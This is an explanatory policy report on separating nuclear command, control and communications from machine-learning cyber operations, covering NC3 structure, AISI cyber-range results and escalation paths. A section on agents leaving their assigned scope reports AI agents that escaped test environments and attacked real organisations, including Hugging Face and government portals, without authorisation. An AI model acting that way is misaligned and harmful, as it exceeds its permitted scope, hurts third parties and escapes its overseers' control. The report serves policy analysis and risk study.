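# Keeping nuclear command and control separate from machine-learning cyber operations

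## Nuclear command systems and the proposal to separate them

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures and equipment that warn a government of nuclear attack, support its decision on whether to use nuclear weapons, and carry its orders to the forces that hold them. The American version has an estimated 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The Congressional Budget Office estimated that sustaining and modernizing them would cost $154 billion from 2025 to 2034.

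Since the late 2010s, several researchers and policy groups have proposed that states keep nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) separate from cyber operations that use machine learning, in which software's behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. They worry that such software makes break-ins easier, and that a break-in to a nuclear command system, or even a strong suspicion of one, could lead to the use of nuclear weapons. The proposals differ on what this separation means.

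### From a warning sensor to a missile crew

The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of its 2020 handbook on nuclear matters, lists five functions: situation monitoring, planning, decision-making, force direction and force management. A single message involves all five over its full path.

*The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes how situation monitoring works when a missile is launched from a silo on another continent. Satellites with infrared sensors detect the heat of its engine within minutes of liftoff, and ground radars in places such as Alaska, Greenland and Britain then track it in mid-flight. Staff combine the detections with intelligence reports, call the sensor sites to check that the data are valid, and pass the result to the commander of NORAD, the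 joint American and Canadian warning command, who judges how likely it is that an attack is under way. The procedure uses two independent sources that work on different physical principles, typically infrared and radar, so that a fault affecting only one kind of sensor will show up as a disagreement between them.

*On the Precipice* (Hays 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists of a hypothetical first strike, gives 15 to 30 minutes of warning for an intercontinental attack and only minutes for some missiles launched from submarines. In that time, officers hold a series of conference calls. They assess the warning on an early call, bring in the President on a later one once the signs of a launch are firm, and oversee the transmission of orders on the last. In 1979, a mishap with a training tape at NORAD led to a threat assessment conference, but the calls went no further.

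Most of the planning for a nuclear strike is finished long before the President decides whether to order one. US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, keeps a library of prepared strike options and can adapt them as a crisis unfolds. A military aide who stays near the President carries the plans and the means to communicate. The President alone makes the decision, and the National Security Council first put that power in writing in 1948, according to *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025). Military advisers may give counsel, but once the President has decided, they must transmit the order and carry it out, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) on the command of nuclear forces.

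Force direction begins when the President proves his identity with a code from a card that he keeps on or near him. The command center in the Pentagon turns his order into an emergency action message, a short encrypted code, and sends it at the same time by radio, by satellite, and by very-low-frequency signals from aircraft that trail long antennas. In a missile field, the crew checks the message against sealed authenticators it received beforehand. Two people must each confirm and act before the missile launches, and nobody can disable it after launch. Force management covers all the earlier work that provides a trained, vetted crew and a working missile.

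An attacker could target any stage of this journey. A system's attack surface is all the points at which an attacker can interact with it, and for NC3 that includes the contractors who write its software, the staff who maintain it, and the commercial satellites and cables that carry part of its traffic. Command systems differ between countries, so a rule that suits one may suit another badly. Russia's is about as sprawling as the American one, while China's is simpler and has less old hardware to replace. India and Pakistan keep a few command hubs close to their political centers, and Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) note in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* that this raises the danger of a single point of failure.

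### Always, never, and after an attack

American NC3 has to meet what its operators call the always/never requirement. Nuclear weapons must always work when the President orders their use, and nobody must ever be able to use them without a proper order. Cortino and Murphy describe these two demands as being in opposition, and the hardware reflects this. Electronic locks inside most American warheads stop anyone who lacks the right code from arming them, but they also slow an authorized launch. Hays writes that the designers intended this delay. Airborne crews can launch land-based missiles if the ground control centers are lost, which makes it more likely that an ordered launch will happen but adds another place from which a launch command can come.

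Strategic Command treats the "always" half as something to measure. A 2020 instruction from the command defines the reliability of command procedures as the probability that crews will receive a valid emergency action message and do everything necessary to commit a weapon, according to Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*. The Nautilus Institute, a research group, obtained the instruction under freedom of information law.

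A nuclear command system can meet the always/never requirement and still lead to a nuclear war by mistake. If a President gives a genuine order because false data showed missiles on the way, the weapons have worked when ordered and nobody has used them without authority. Several proposals for separation aim to prevent this kind of failure.

NC3 must also survive long enough to be useful. Deterrence relies heavily on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack, because an aggressor who could destroy the other side's means of retaliation would have much less to fear. Submarines are the hardest weapons to find but also the hardest to reach by radio, and a submarine that survives but never hears from its government adds little to the threat of retaliation. Britain partly addresses this with "letters of last resort", in which the Prime Minister tells submarine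 captains what to do if all communication is lost. Hays found no public evidence that American submarines carry anything similar. The United States relies instead on a hardened minimum network, the "thin-line", which is supposed to connect the President with commanders through any attack. Second-strike capability therefore depends partly on communications equipment, and an opponent could weaken it without sinking any submarines.

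### What counts as a machine-learning cyber operation

A cyber operation is an attempt to spy on, disrupt or defend computer systems. A machine-learning cyber operation relies on trained models, which range from aids that help programmers find bugs to agents that act on their own. The line between this and ordinary cyber operations is less sharp than it looks, because people automated much of the work long ago. In fuzzing, for example, a program feeds a target large numbers of inputs until one exposes a flaw, and it needs no trained model.

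Avin and Amadae (2019), in *Autonomy and machine learning at the interface of nuclear weapons*, a chapter in a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) volume, argue that machine learning increases the scale of attackers' existing capabilities, cuts the cost of staff and training, and makes victims less likely to discover or trace an attack. They do not think it gives attackers a wholly new capability. In his talk *AI's Implications for Nuclear Weapons Systems*, Reiner, the head of the Institute for Security and Technology, described attackers who already used such tools to pick targets and find weaknesses faster, but he still classed agents that run an operation from start to finish as a potential development.

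The use of artificial intelligence inside NC3 is a separate issue from machine-learning cyber operations, although the two are often covered together. Hays reviews a range of suggested uses: models that fuse radar and satellite data, models that simulate how an adversary might respond to a move, and, far more controversially, automation close to the release of weapons. A model that distinguishes warheads from space debris, drafts strike options, or even has the power to order a launch does not attack or defend computers. Such models raise questions of judgement and reliability that would exist even if there were no cyberattacks.

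If the military installed a trained model to watch NC3's own networks for intruders and cut off suspicious connections, that would be a machine-learning cyber operation inside NC3. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research arm, is developing autonomous agents of roughly this kind for critical military networks. People who agree on nearly everything else about separation may disagree about such a tool.

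### Three forms of separation

No single text sets out the proposal in full. It comes in three forms, which restrict different things and protect different parties.

| Form | What the state does | Whose NC3 it protects | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | Keeps machine learning, including defensive tools, out of its own NC3 | Its own | Attackers outside who use machine learning |
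| Isolation | Allows no usable data path between its NC3 and networks where machine-learning cyber tools run | Its own | Attacks through suppliers, staff or physical access |
| Non-targeting | Does not direct cyber operations at another state's NC3 | Other states' | Flaws in its own NC3, and attackers who have made no such pledge |

Avin and Amadae support all three, but exclusion most firmly. They want states to avoid machine learning and autonomy in nuclear systems and to write the ban into procurement policy, and they endorse similar advice that the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, published in 2018. Their main reason is that developers cannot scrutinize learned behaviour as closely as written rules. They add that an adversary can craft inputs that reliably make a trained model err, and in 2019 they knew of no robust fix. The ban would also cover the intelligence and surveillance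 systems that feed the launch chain, and it would be stricter for components closer to critical decisions.

In their table of protective measures, they also allow machine learning for monitoring supply chains, civilian infrastructure, personnel and conventional surveillance, but they list monitoring for NC3 itself without that permission. So they would let a trained model look for tampering at a supplier's factory but not inside the command network.

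They give much less argument for isolation. They list "system isolation" as one of eleven peacetime protections for NC3 but do not develop it there. The reasoning has to be drawn from their general remarks on security, where they explain that an air gap, the physical separation of a computer from other networks, forces an attacker to gain physical access. The Department of Defense provides better support. It states that its older NC3 had minimal vulnerability to cyber effects because it was isolated from the global internet, and that risks will accelerate as systems migrate to internet protocols. The department offers no figures, and it draws a different conclusion, since it plans to go ahead with the migration and build in cyber defenses. If anything, its statement about the value of isolation is more persuasive because it is giving isolation up.

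Non-targeting addresses a limit of the other two measures. Avin and Amadae observe that a state can keep machine learning out of its own systems but cannot by itself stop another state from using machine learning against them. They therefore call for an international norm against cyber operations on nuclear systems and the people who run them. The norm covers attacks with or without trained models, including influence campaigns that might sway officials or recruits. States without warheads would also have reason to join, since some have NC3 systems. Hayes, Kampmark and colleagues (2019) counted nine states with nuclear weapons and fourteen with NC3 systems. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, has also written a framework relevant to what states might promise one another.

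The SIPRI chapter makes two recommendations beyond separation. Avin and Amadae want states to limit the weaponization of machine learning in general, particularly for cyberattack and propaganda, because techniques move easily from one domain to another. Reiner describes attackers already using these tools, which suggests that this recommendation is out of date. Avin and Amadae also want nuclear-armed states to share security practices, including with rivals. The reasoning for this remains stronger, because if Russia's command system malfunctioned, the United States might well suffer most.

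The chapter makes a policy argument and does not test any measures. Avin and Amadae wrote its two attack scenarios, one of which concerns the search for flaws in an opponent's nuclear computers, as illustrations and without classified information. They concede that it is not easy to show how compromising a peripheral system would lead to an unauthorized launch. This weakens their argument less than it might, because they are mostly concerned with how a compromise would affect a government's confidence in its weapons, which could suffer even if no hacker could launch them.

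### Why human control of launch is a different rule

Governments have found it easier to agree that a human must make the decision to use nuclear weapons than to agree on separation. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of American nuclear policy, commits the United States to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a presidential decision on nuclear use. Congress added a policy statement to the defense authorization act for 2025 that artificial intelligence should not compromise nuclear safeguards. In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. These commitments do not establish any of the three forms of separation.

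In a hypothetical state, only the president can order a launch, and missile crews work in pairs. The state lacks exclusion because its warning center uses a trained model to merge satellite and radar data. It lacks isolation because the center receives software updates over a maintenance network that also connects to an ordinary defense network, where a machine-learning security agent runs. It lacks non-targeting because its cyber command uses trained models to search for flaws in a rival's early-warning computers. If an intruder used the maintenance network to alter what the warning center displays, the president would still have sole authority to order a launch, but would have only a few minutes to decide and would be relying on false information.

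Exclusion and isolation also do not guarantee human consent to a launch. A launch mechanism that followed fixed rules, contained no trained model and had no outside connection would satisfy both, yet could fire without anyone's consent. A state that wants both separation and human consent has to adopt rules for each.

American policy shows that keeping a human in the loop does not necessarily keep machine learning out of nuclear command. The Congressional Research Service reports that General Anthony Cotton, as head of Strategic Command, promised both to keep a human in the loop and to use artificial intelligence to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". These promises are compatible, but they describe a command system with more machine learning in it.

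### The argument in four premises

Put in its barest form, the argument for separation runs as follows.

1. Machine learning makes NC3 easier to compromise.
2. Compromise of NC3, or fear of it, raises the chance of nuclear use.
3. Separation reduces compromise.
4. States can achieve separation at an acceptable cost.

The first premise rests on a view of security described by Avin and Amadae, in which no computer system is perfectly secure and defenders can only make attacks harder and riskier until they stop being practical. If trained models make attacks easy enough, an "effectively secure" system becomes "effectively insecure" without any change to the system itself. Defenders can use the same models, though. Reiner's institute judged at the time of his talk that, phishing and deepfakes aside, the advantage was moving toward the defender, but he expected that period to end fairly soon.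 The premise requires that attackers gain more than defenders against this particular kind of target, with its old hardware, closed networks and vetted staff. Evidence from ordinary corporate networks applies to it only imperfectly.

The second premise covers both actual compromise and the fear of it, and either can occur without the other. A government may be compromised without knowing it and issue threats that it cannot back up. Or it may be safe but believe it is vulnerable, which Avin and Amadae fear could push it to strike first. If fear alone can do damage, a state would need to be able to satisfy itself, during a crisis, that the separation still held.

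Much of the disagreement concerns the third premise, because it can be true of one form of separation and false of another. Exclusion keeps out models that an adversary could fool, but also models that might catch the adversary. If those models are the better defense, exclusion would make NC3 easier to break into than before. Isolation does not protect against a component that arrived from the factory with a flaw. Non-targeting reduces compromise only to the extent that other states keep their commitments, and this kind of espionage is hard to detect.

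The expense of exclusion or isolation would probably be a smaller problem than the disruption to military plans and operations. The Department of Defense requires its modern systems to be capable of operating on internet-like networks, and Strategic Command regards artificial intelligence as central to the current modernization, so a government that adopted either measure would be reversing existing plans. Saltini and colleagues point out that most American NC3 systems also serve conventional missions. To isolate those systems, the armed forces would have to build a second set for nuclear use alone or cut their conventional forces off from the same networks.

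## What machine learning adds to cyberattacks on nuclear command systems

The first premise, that machine learning makes NC3 easier to compromise, is mostly a claim about the resources an attack requires. Avin and Amadae see each safeguard as a way to make an attack require more resources. For example, the rule that two people must act together to arm a nuclear weapon forces an attacker to corrupt two insiders instead of one.

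Cryptography can offer a stronger guarantee within narrow limits, because breaking a good cipher can take an astronomical amount of computing power. Nobody can offer a comparable guarantee for everything NC3 depends on, from satellites to contractors. Even the guarantee for ciphers may be weakening. In December 2026 the US National Security Agency described discoveries by AI companies, together with possible advances in quantum computing, as a "significant threat" to systems that protect key information, according to CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement*. The warning concerned digital defenses in general, such as those behind online banking and government information, and is far from evidence that anyone could read or forge a launch order.

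A fall in the cost of an attack matters only if it crosses the level at which attackers used to give up, and for NC3 that level is not public. Even for ordinary targets, Lohn (2025) notes in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, estimates of what an offensive operation costs differ by a factor of about a million. The cost argument can therefore show the direction of change but not when an attack on NC3 becomes practical. Money is also unlikely to be the main limit on a large intelligence service, which can pay for almost any operation but has a limited number of skilled people and does not want to get caught. Avin and Amadae include the fear of retaliation among an attacker's costs.

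### The attack in stages

Avin and Amadae illustrate the argument with a country A that wants a reliable way to monitor, degrade or disrupt the nuclear systems of a country B. Country A first needs to find out what hardware and software country B has installed and who supplied it. This is traditional intelligence work, and trained models help by sorting through large volumes of trade, budget and logistics records, most of them irrelevant. Country A might also try to become a supplier itself, but a model would help much less with that.

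Country A next looks for flaws in the software. With its own copy, it can search without time pressure, and trained models speed up the search. This part of the 2019 scenario holds up best, because models have since become much better at finding flaws. Krishnan (2026), in *Anthropic's Nuclear Bomb*, an essay whose title is a metaphor, reports that Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026, found and exploited a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system common on high-security servers. The model had also found thousands of previously unknown flaws in other software, and developers had fixed fewer than 1% of them when Krishnan wrote. These flaws are in widely used products, so they matter to NC3 only where it uses the same products.

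Finally, country A has to hide its operation. It works through other people's poorly protected computers and uses trained models to make its traffic look like normal traffic. If this succeeds, country B may not discover the operation, or may be unable to say who was behind it. There is less public evidence about this stage than about finding flaws, even though an operation against a nuclear power depends heavily on staying hidden.

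Avin and Amadae did not claim that any of these stages was new, and events in 2026 support this view. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. The NCSC said that the attackers were exploiting old weaknesses with tools that gave them no abilities ordinary attackers lacked, but that the attacks had become faster, more persistent and cheaper.

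### What cheap attempts buy

A lower cost per attempt could matter even if each attempt is no more likely to succeed. Suppose that each attempt to break into a system has a 0.1% chance of success, independent of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is then 1 − (1 − 0.001)^*n*. If the cost of an attempt fell to a hundredth of what it was, an attacker who could previously afford ten attempts could afford 1,000, and the chance of at least one success would rise from about 1% to about 63%. All the numbers in this example are invented.

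Real attempts are not independent, mainly because they all have the same target. Suppose instead that there is a 1% chance that the system has any weakness this attacker could use, and that if it has one, each attempt has a 10% chance of finding it. The first attempt still has a 0.1% chance of success, as before. But if the system has no such weakness, every attempt will fail, however many the attacker makes.

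| Number of attempts | Chance of success if attempts are independent | Chance of success if the weakness may not exist |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.0% |

Attempts can also alert the defender. If each attempt in the first case has a 0.1% chance of success and a 1% chance of alerting a defender, who then closes off the route for good, the attacker wins only about one time in eleven, however many attempts the budget allows. Stealth matters more than volume here, because cutting the chance of an alert from 1% to 0.1% would raise the attacker's chance of winning to one in two.

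The lack of independence between attempts sometimes helps the attacker. Someone who learns from each failure has a better chance the next time, and someone who practices on a copy can fail repeatedly without alerting anybody. An attacker can also spread attempts over hundreds of contractors, each with its own staff and mistakes. Those attempts are much closer to independent than a thousand attempts on one hardened system. The simple calculation assumes independence, so it is more accurate for the edge of NC3 than for its core.

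### Measured capability in 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, measures their cyber skills in two ways. It gives them short, self-contained tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in one program, and it has them attack "ranges", which are simulated networks where an attack takes many steps.

For the short tasks, AISI estimates how long each would take a human expert, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, leaves open whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. The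 test also had too few long tasks to measure further progress well. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. The doubling time therefore summarizes progress in 2025 fairly well but is a poor guide to progress since then.

Cyber ranges give a better picture of recent progress. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small company network that AISI thinks would take a human about 20 hours. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two OpenAI models had completed AISI's hardest range.

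| Range | What it simulates | Date reported | Complete solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Small, weakly defended company network | April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | As above | May 2026 | Newer version of Mythos Preview: 6 of 10; GPT-5.5: 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Network that includes industrial control equipment | May 2026 | Newer version of Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 |
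| Zero Energy | Hardened company network with no planted weakness | December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12; GPT-6 Astra: 11 of 11; GPT-5.6 Sol: none |

Zero Energy is the most relevant of these to NC3, because its designers tried to make it secure. They built it with the help of a security company, and the NCSC helped review its design. It has separate zones for ordinary business, administration and research, and the models had to gain administrative control of the research zone. AISI had not deliberately built in a route to it. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the models gained control by testing ideas about how the defenses worked, combining what they found on different machines, and building or repairing their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this in its earlier ranges.

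A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run on AISI's cyber range took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had spent five months building the range and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. That error, by specialists who follow the field closely, is a reason to be cautious about any forecast that a particular kind of network will stay out of reach.

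The results also show that real attempts are far from independent. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while its two successors, only a few months later, succeeded on every run they finished. More attempts with the older model would probably have achieved little. On this evidence, the owner of a hardened network faces less risk from an attacker who keeps trying with the same tool than from one who gets a newer tool.

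The company Irregular tested whether GPT-6 Astra could find new flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports success rates of 63% on easy challenges, 30% on medium ones and 39% on hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite". AISI ran different tests and also found a large improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol.

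OpenAI trains the public version of Astra to refuse such work, but AISI ran its tests with the safeguards off. In OpenAI's own tests of attempts to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A state could also use its own models or open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. In July 2026 AISI estimated that the best open-weight model it tested was four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber skills, down from six to ten months for models released in the first nine months of 2025. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, expects open models to match Astra's cyber skills during 2027. The possible attackers would then include many more groups than the intelligence services that have always had these skills.

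### What the ranges leave out

The Zero Energy network ran automated protection software on its machines, but it had no security team or AI system to investigate alerts and respond to them. The earlier ranges did not penalize a model for setting off alarms. The ranges measure the chance that an attempt succeeds but give almost no information about the chance that it alerts a defender who shuts the route. For a target like NC3, the chance of alerting a defender may matter more. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Haigh's warning that the result gives no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

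AISI had also turned off one of Windows' main built-in protections because it did not work well inside the simulation, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onward. The network was small, with no real users and none of the clutter that builds up over decades. A configuration error also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the machines on the outside, although they still had no passwords.

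The ranges consist mostly of ordinary commercial products, and a model can learn about these from a great deal of public writing. The older parts of NC3 include custom and classified equipment that a model would know little about. It is hard to judge how much protection this gives. Fewer experts, friendly or hostile, have looked for flaws in obscure equipment, and an attacker who obtained a copy could start to find them. The protection will also shrink as the Department of Defense moves its systems to internet protocols. Zero Energy already resembles a military network more than a corporate one in one respect, since it runs entirely on its owner's premises, which AISI notes is unusual for a company today.

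AISI thinks its results understate what the models can do in other ways. Better software around the model, a larger budget or human guidance could all improve the results, and AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. This last gap matters most for NC3, because a government planning a cyberattack on these systems would have no reason to use a model alone. It would give the model to an experienced team with intelligence about the target, and none of these tests measures how much such a team would gain.

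### Agents that leave their assigned scope

All of this concerns attackers who choose their targets. A different problem became public in the summer of 2026. AI agents had attacked systems that nobody had told them to attack.

The best-known case came in July, when OpenAI agents undergoing a cyber test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by Booz Allen, a consultancy that sells cyber services to governments, says the system found new flaws, escaped from its test environment and broke into Hugging Face's working network.

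AISI had its own incident the same month. It had been running a cyber challenge with open internet access and some safety filters off to see what the models could do. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. In 10 of the challenge's 122 runs, which used several models, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Because AISI had deliberately made the conditions permissive, this rate of about 8% is weak evidence of how often an ordinary agent would do this.

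Government systems were also affected. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive at the security firm Mitiga, lists US State Department web forms and the Medicare portal run by Services Australia. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorized actions between July and October, and the article's own tally is over 80. About half of the incidents reached an outside party. The higher figure comes from one person whose company sells protection against such incidents, but the disclosed cases are enough to show that this was not an isolated event.

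These incidents are weak evidence that an agent could accidentally get into NC3. None of the named victims is a closed military network. The agents could reach the websites, company networks and public portals because those systems and the agents' own test machines were all on the internet.

A machine-learning agent could enter nuclear systems that the state using it never meant to attack. Suppose a cyber command gave an agent a conventional military target, and the agent went beyond it into a neighbouring system that also served nuclear forces. If the state had pledged not to target nuclear systems, it would have kept to the wording of its pledge, but the other side would still have found an intruder in its nuclear systems. A ban on choosing such targets would also need a rule about the agents a state releases near them.

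The responsible party can also take a long time to find out. According to the TechRadar piece, a false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, and OpenAI told Australia of the breach there 84 days after it happened. A government that didn't yet know it was responsible for an intrusion could sincerely deny it.

### Whether access or skill is the obstacle

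Sceptics answer that nearly all of this evidence is about skill, and that the difficulty of gaining access, not a lack of skill, has kept attackers out of NC3. In their view, an attacker who cannot connect to a closed network gains nothing from a model, however well it would perform inside. AISI similarly says of its own results that an attacker would still have to gain initial access and avoid or outpace any security team that was watching. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, also distinguishes breaking into a network from starting inside it.

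Figures on how ordinary attacks begin partly support the sceptics. The NCSC's annual report, as summarized in ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had*, found that 88% of incidents at large organizations started through a public-facing application, phishing, the misuse of a valid account, or a remote service. A network with no outside connection should have no public-facing applications or remote services to attack. Phishing and account misuse work through people, so they remain possible wherever staff use both the closed network and ordinary email, though attackers would still need some way to carry whatever they gained into the closed network.

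The most capable models run in data centers, so on a network with no outside connection, they could not observe what was happening and decide what to do next, as the Astra models did for hours in Zero Energy. Discussions of autonomous agents often overlook this difficulty. Such a model could help people prepare an attack, but whatever they sent in would have to work without further instructions. They might include a smaller model in the attack, but it would be less capable and easier to notice.

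Access to NC3 may be easier to get than its owners believe, which would weaken the sceptics' case. Attackers got the Stuxnet program into an isolated Iranian enrichment plant years before any of these models existed. Suppliers are another way in. Travis Veillon, a logistics specialist with the US Army Corps of Engineers, argues in *Claude Mythos Preview and the Erosion of Cyber Defense* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) that models will pick out the weaker firms in the defense industry and use them as indirect routes to more sensitive systems. He gives no cases to support this forecast, but it matches the target-research stage of Avin and Amadae's scenario, the stage where a model needs no access.

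Network owners are also often wrong about their networks' boundaries. The error that gave the Astra models their head start was in a network that specialists had spent months designing to be secure. According to the TechRadar piece, Anthropic's agents attacked real organizations partly because the company had misunderstood its evaluation partner and connected the test machines to the live internet, while the models' instructions described an offline simulation. Military networks have stricter procedures, but 2018 studies by the US Government Accountability Office and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, cited by Avin and Amadae, found that American military systems, including networked parts that nuclear forces need, were vulnerable to digital attack.

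Krishnan describes a broader objection from sceptics, an older view among cybersecurity scholars that attackers succeed because defenders manage their systems badly, and that hacking seldom produces decisive political effects. He thinks this no longer holds, because an attacking model needs to find only one flaw, while defenders must fix them all and bureaucracy slows them down. Lohn's review is more cautious. It weighs the claim that attackers need only one success against the claim that they must get through every layer of defense, and finds no single answer to whether AI will favor attack or defense. Both claims partly apply to NC3. It has many layers of defense and carefully vetted staff, but its software changes slowly, so a flaw that a model finds tomorrow could stay open for years. Defenders could use the same models to find the flaw first, if the rules for NC3 allowed it.

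Other sceptics raised narrower doubts about the models themselves. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) recounts that by June 2026 some were accusing Anthropic of exaggerating what Mythos could do, and pointing out that GPT-5.5 was about as good on a range of tests. Whether or not Anthropic exaggerated, the Zero Energy results largely rebut the general claim that AI's cyber capabilities are overstated.

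There is good evidence that machine learning can help attackers against the outer parts of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), such as contractors, maintenance networks and commercial links. Attempts there take little effort, there are many ways in, and the equipment resembles systems that models have already compromised. Attacking the closed core still requires getting in by some other means, such as a supplier, an insider or a forgotten connection. Machine learning would then shorten the preparation, and if the connection stayed open, it could carry out much of the rest of the attack.

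## How a cyber operation could lead to nuclear use

The second premise in the argument for separation is that a compromise of NC3, or the fear of one, raises the chance of nuclear use. No public case confirms or refutes this. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, point out that no database of attacks on NC3 exists, and governments would probably keep the details of a successful one secret. Researchers have had to rely on theory, wargames, and equipment failures that could have been mistaken for attacks.

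### Three paths

Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, separates three paths from a cyber operation to nuclear use.

In deliberate escalation, a government chooses to use nuclear weapons as part of its strategy, perhaps to win a war or avoid losing one. Suppose a country with a few dozen missiles is losing a border war, and its engineers find the enemy's code in the network that carries launch orders. Its leaders fire the missiles that night because they think they may be unable to by morning. The enemy could also strike first if it is sure the country cannot retaliate with its missiles. In its 2022 law on nuclear forces, North Korea threatens preemptive use if its leaders judge that a "fatal military attack against important strategic objects" is coming.

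Inadvertent escalation is nuclear use that results from steps in a conventional conflict that were not meant to provoke it. For example, a country at war might shut down a satellite ground station because it carries orders to the enemy's air force. If the station also relays missile warnings, the enemy's leaders would lose part of their view of incoming missiles. They could mistake the shutdown for the start of a nuclear attack and launch their own nuclear weapons before the expected strike arrives.

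In accidental or unauthorized use, the government never decides to use a nuclear weapon. Suppose that during a crisis a government distrusts its communications and lets submarine captains fire if they lose contact and believe the capital has been destroyed. An intruder then garbles the last messages to one submarine and cuts its link, and the captain wrongly concludes that the conditions for firing have been met.

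A president's genuine order in response to a false warning does not fit neatly into any of these categories, though Schneider groups false warnings with inadvertent escalation. The distinction between a leader's mistake and a crew's mistake matters because the two-person rule for launch can stop a rogue officer but does not stop such an order.

### What each kind of interference does

In a false warning, sensors or displays show missiles that do not exist, which contributes most directly to inadvertent escalation. A state seems unlikely to cause one on purpose, since it would be inviting a nuclear strike on itself. The more likely causes are a third party or an intruder who accidentally breaks a system while pursuing another goal. Schneider thinks an attacker who altered the data from a few sensors would struggle to change the overall picture, because the other sensors would reveal the error.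 She worries more about the centers that combine the data, where an attacker could alter the picture after the sensors' data have been checked against each other.

A government that expects to lose contact with its forces has a reason to escalate deliberately while it can still give orders. *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2016) explains that the attacker has a reason to hurry too. Cutting an enemy's communications for a few hours achieves nothing by itself, because the enemy will repair them and then expect the worst. The attacker therefore has one chance to follow up with a strike on the weapons.

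Gartzke and Lindsay cite an American program from the Cold War, CANOPY WING, as a sign that governments have thought this way. An East German intelligence officer obtained documents describing the program, allegedly from a source in NATO. They describe plans to block Soviet communications just before an attack and use computer-simulated voices to pass false commands to aircraft and submarines. The details remain sketchy, and the program relied on electronic warfare rather than hacking. Gartzke and Lindsay argue that cyber operations could now achieve many of the same effects more covertly.

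Corrupted data could lead to nuclear use even without falsely showing an attack. If operators find that a few readings are wrong, they may stop trusting the rest, especially if algorithms processed the data in ways they do not understand. Schneider considers interference that undermines this trust the most dangerous kind, and she links it to accidental use when forces are already on alert and local commanders have the authority to launch. Her argument is weaker without those conditions, because operators who distrust their screens have a good reason to wait. She acknowledges that people have tended to be very cautious in past false alarms and in wargames.

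A government that doubts its nuclear command and control system works may put its forces on alert, give lower commanders launch authority or automate part of the launch process. Each step makes accidental use more likely. Gartzke and Lindsay observe that doubt can also make a government more careful about starting a conflict. Theory alone cannot establish whether fear of compromise raises or lowers the risk of nuclear use overall.

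### Fault, spy or attacker

In October 2010, a launch control center at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost contact with 50 Minuteman III missiles for most of an hour. The Air Force traced the failure to faulty hardware. The United States was not in a crisis at the time, so officers had good reason to suspect the equipment first. If the same failure had happened during a war with another nuclear power, the crews would have had the same information but much more reason to suspect sabotage.

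The warning side of NC3 has produced similar failures. Gartzke and Lindsay recount that faulty computer parts and loose circuits have given NORAD false signs of missile launches. They infer that an attacker could in principle cause such errors on purpose. They add that NORAD caught its mistakes and that causing a false warning deliberately would be far harder than causing one by accident.

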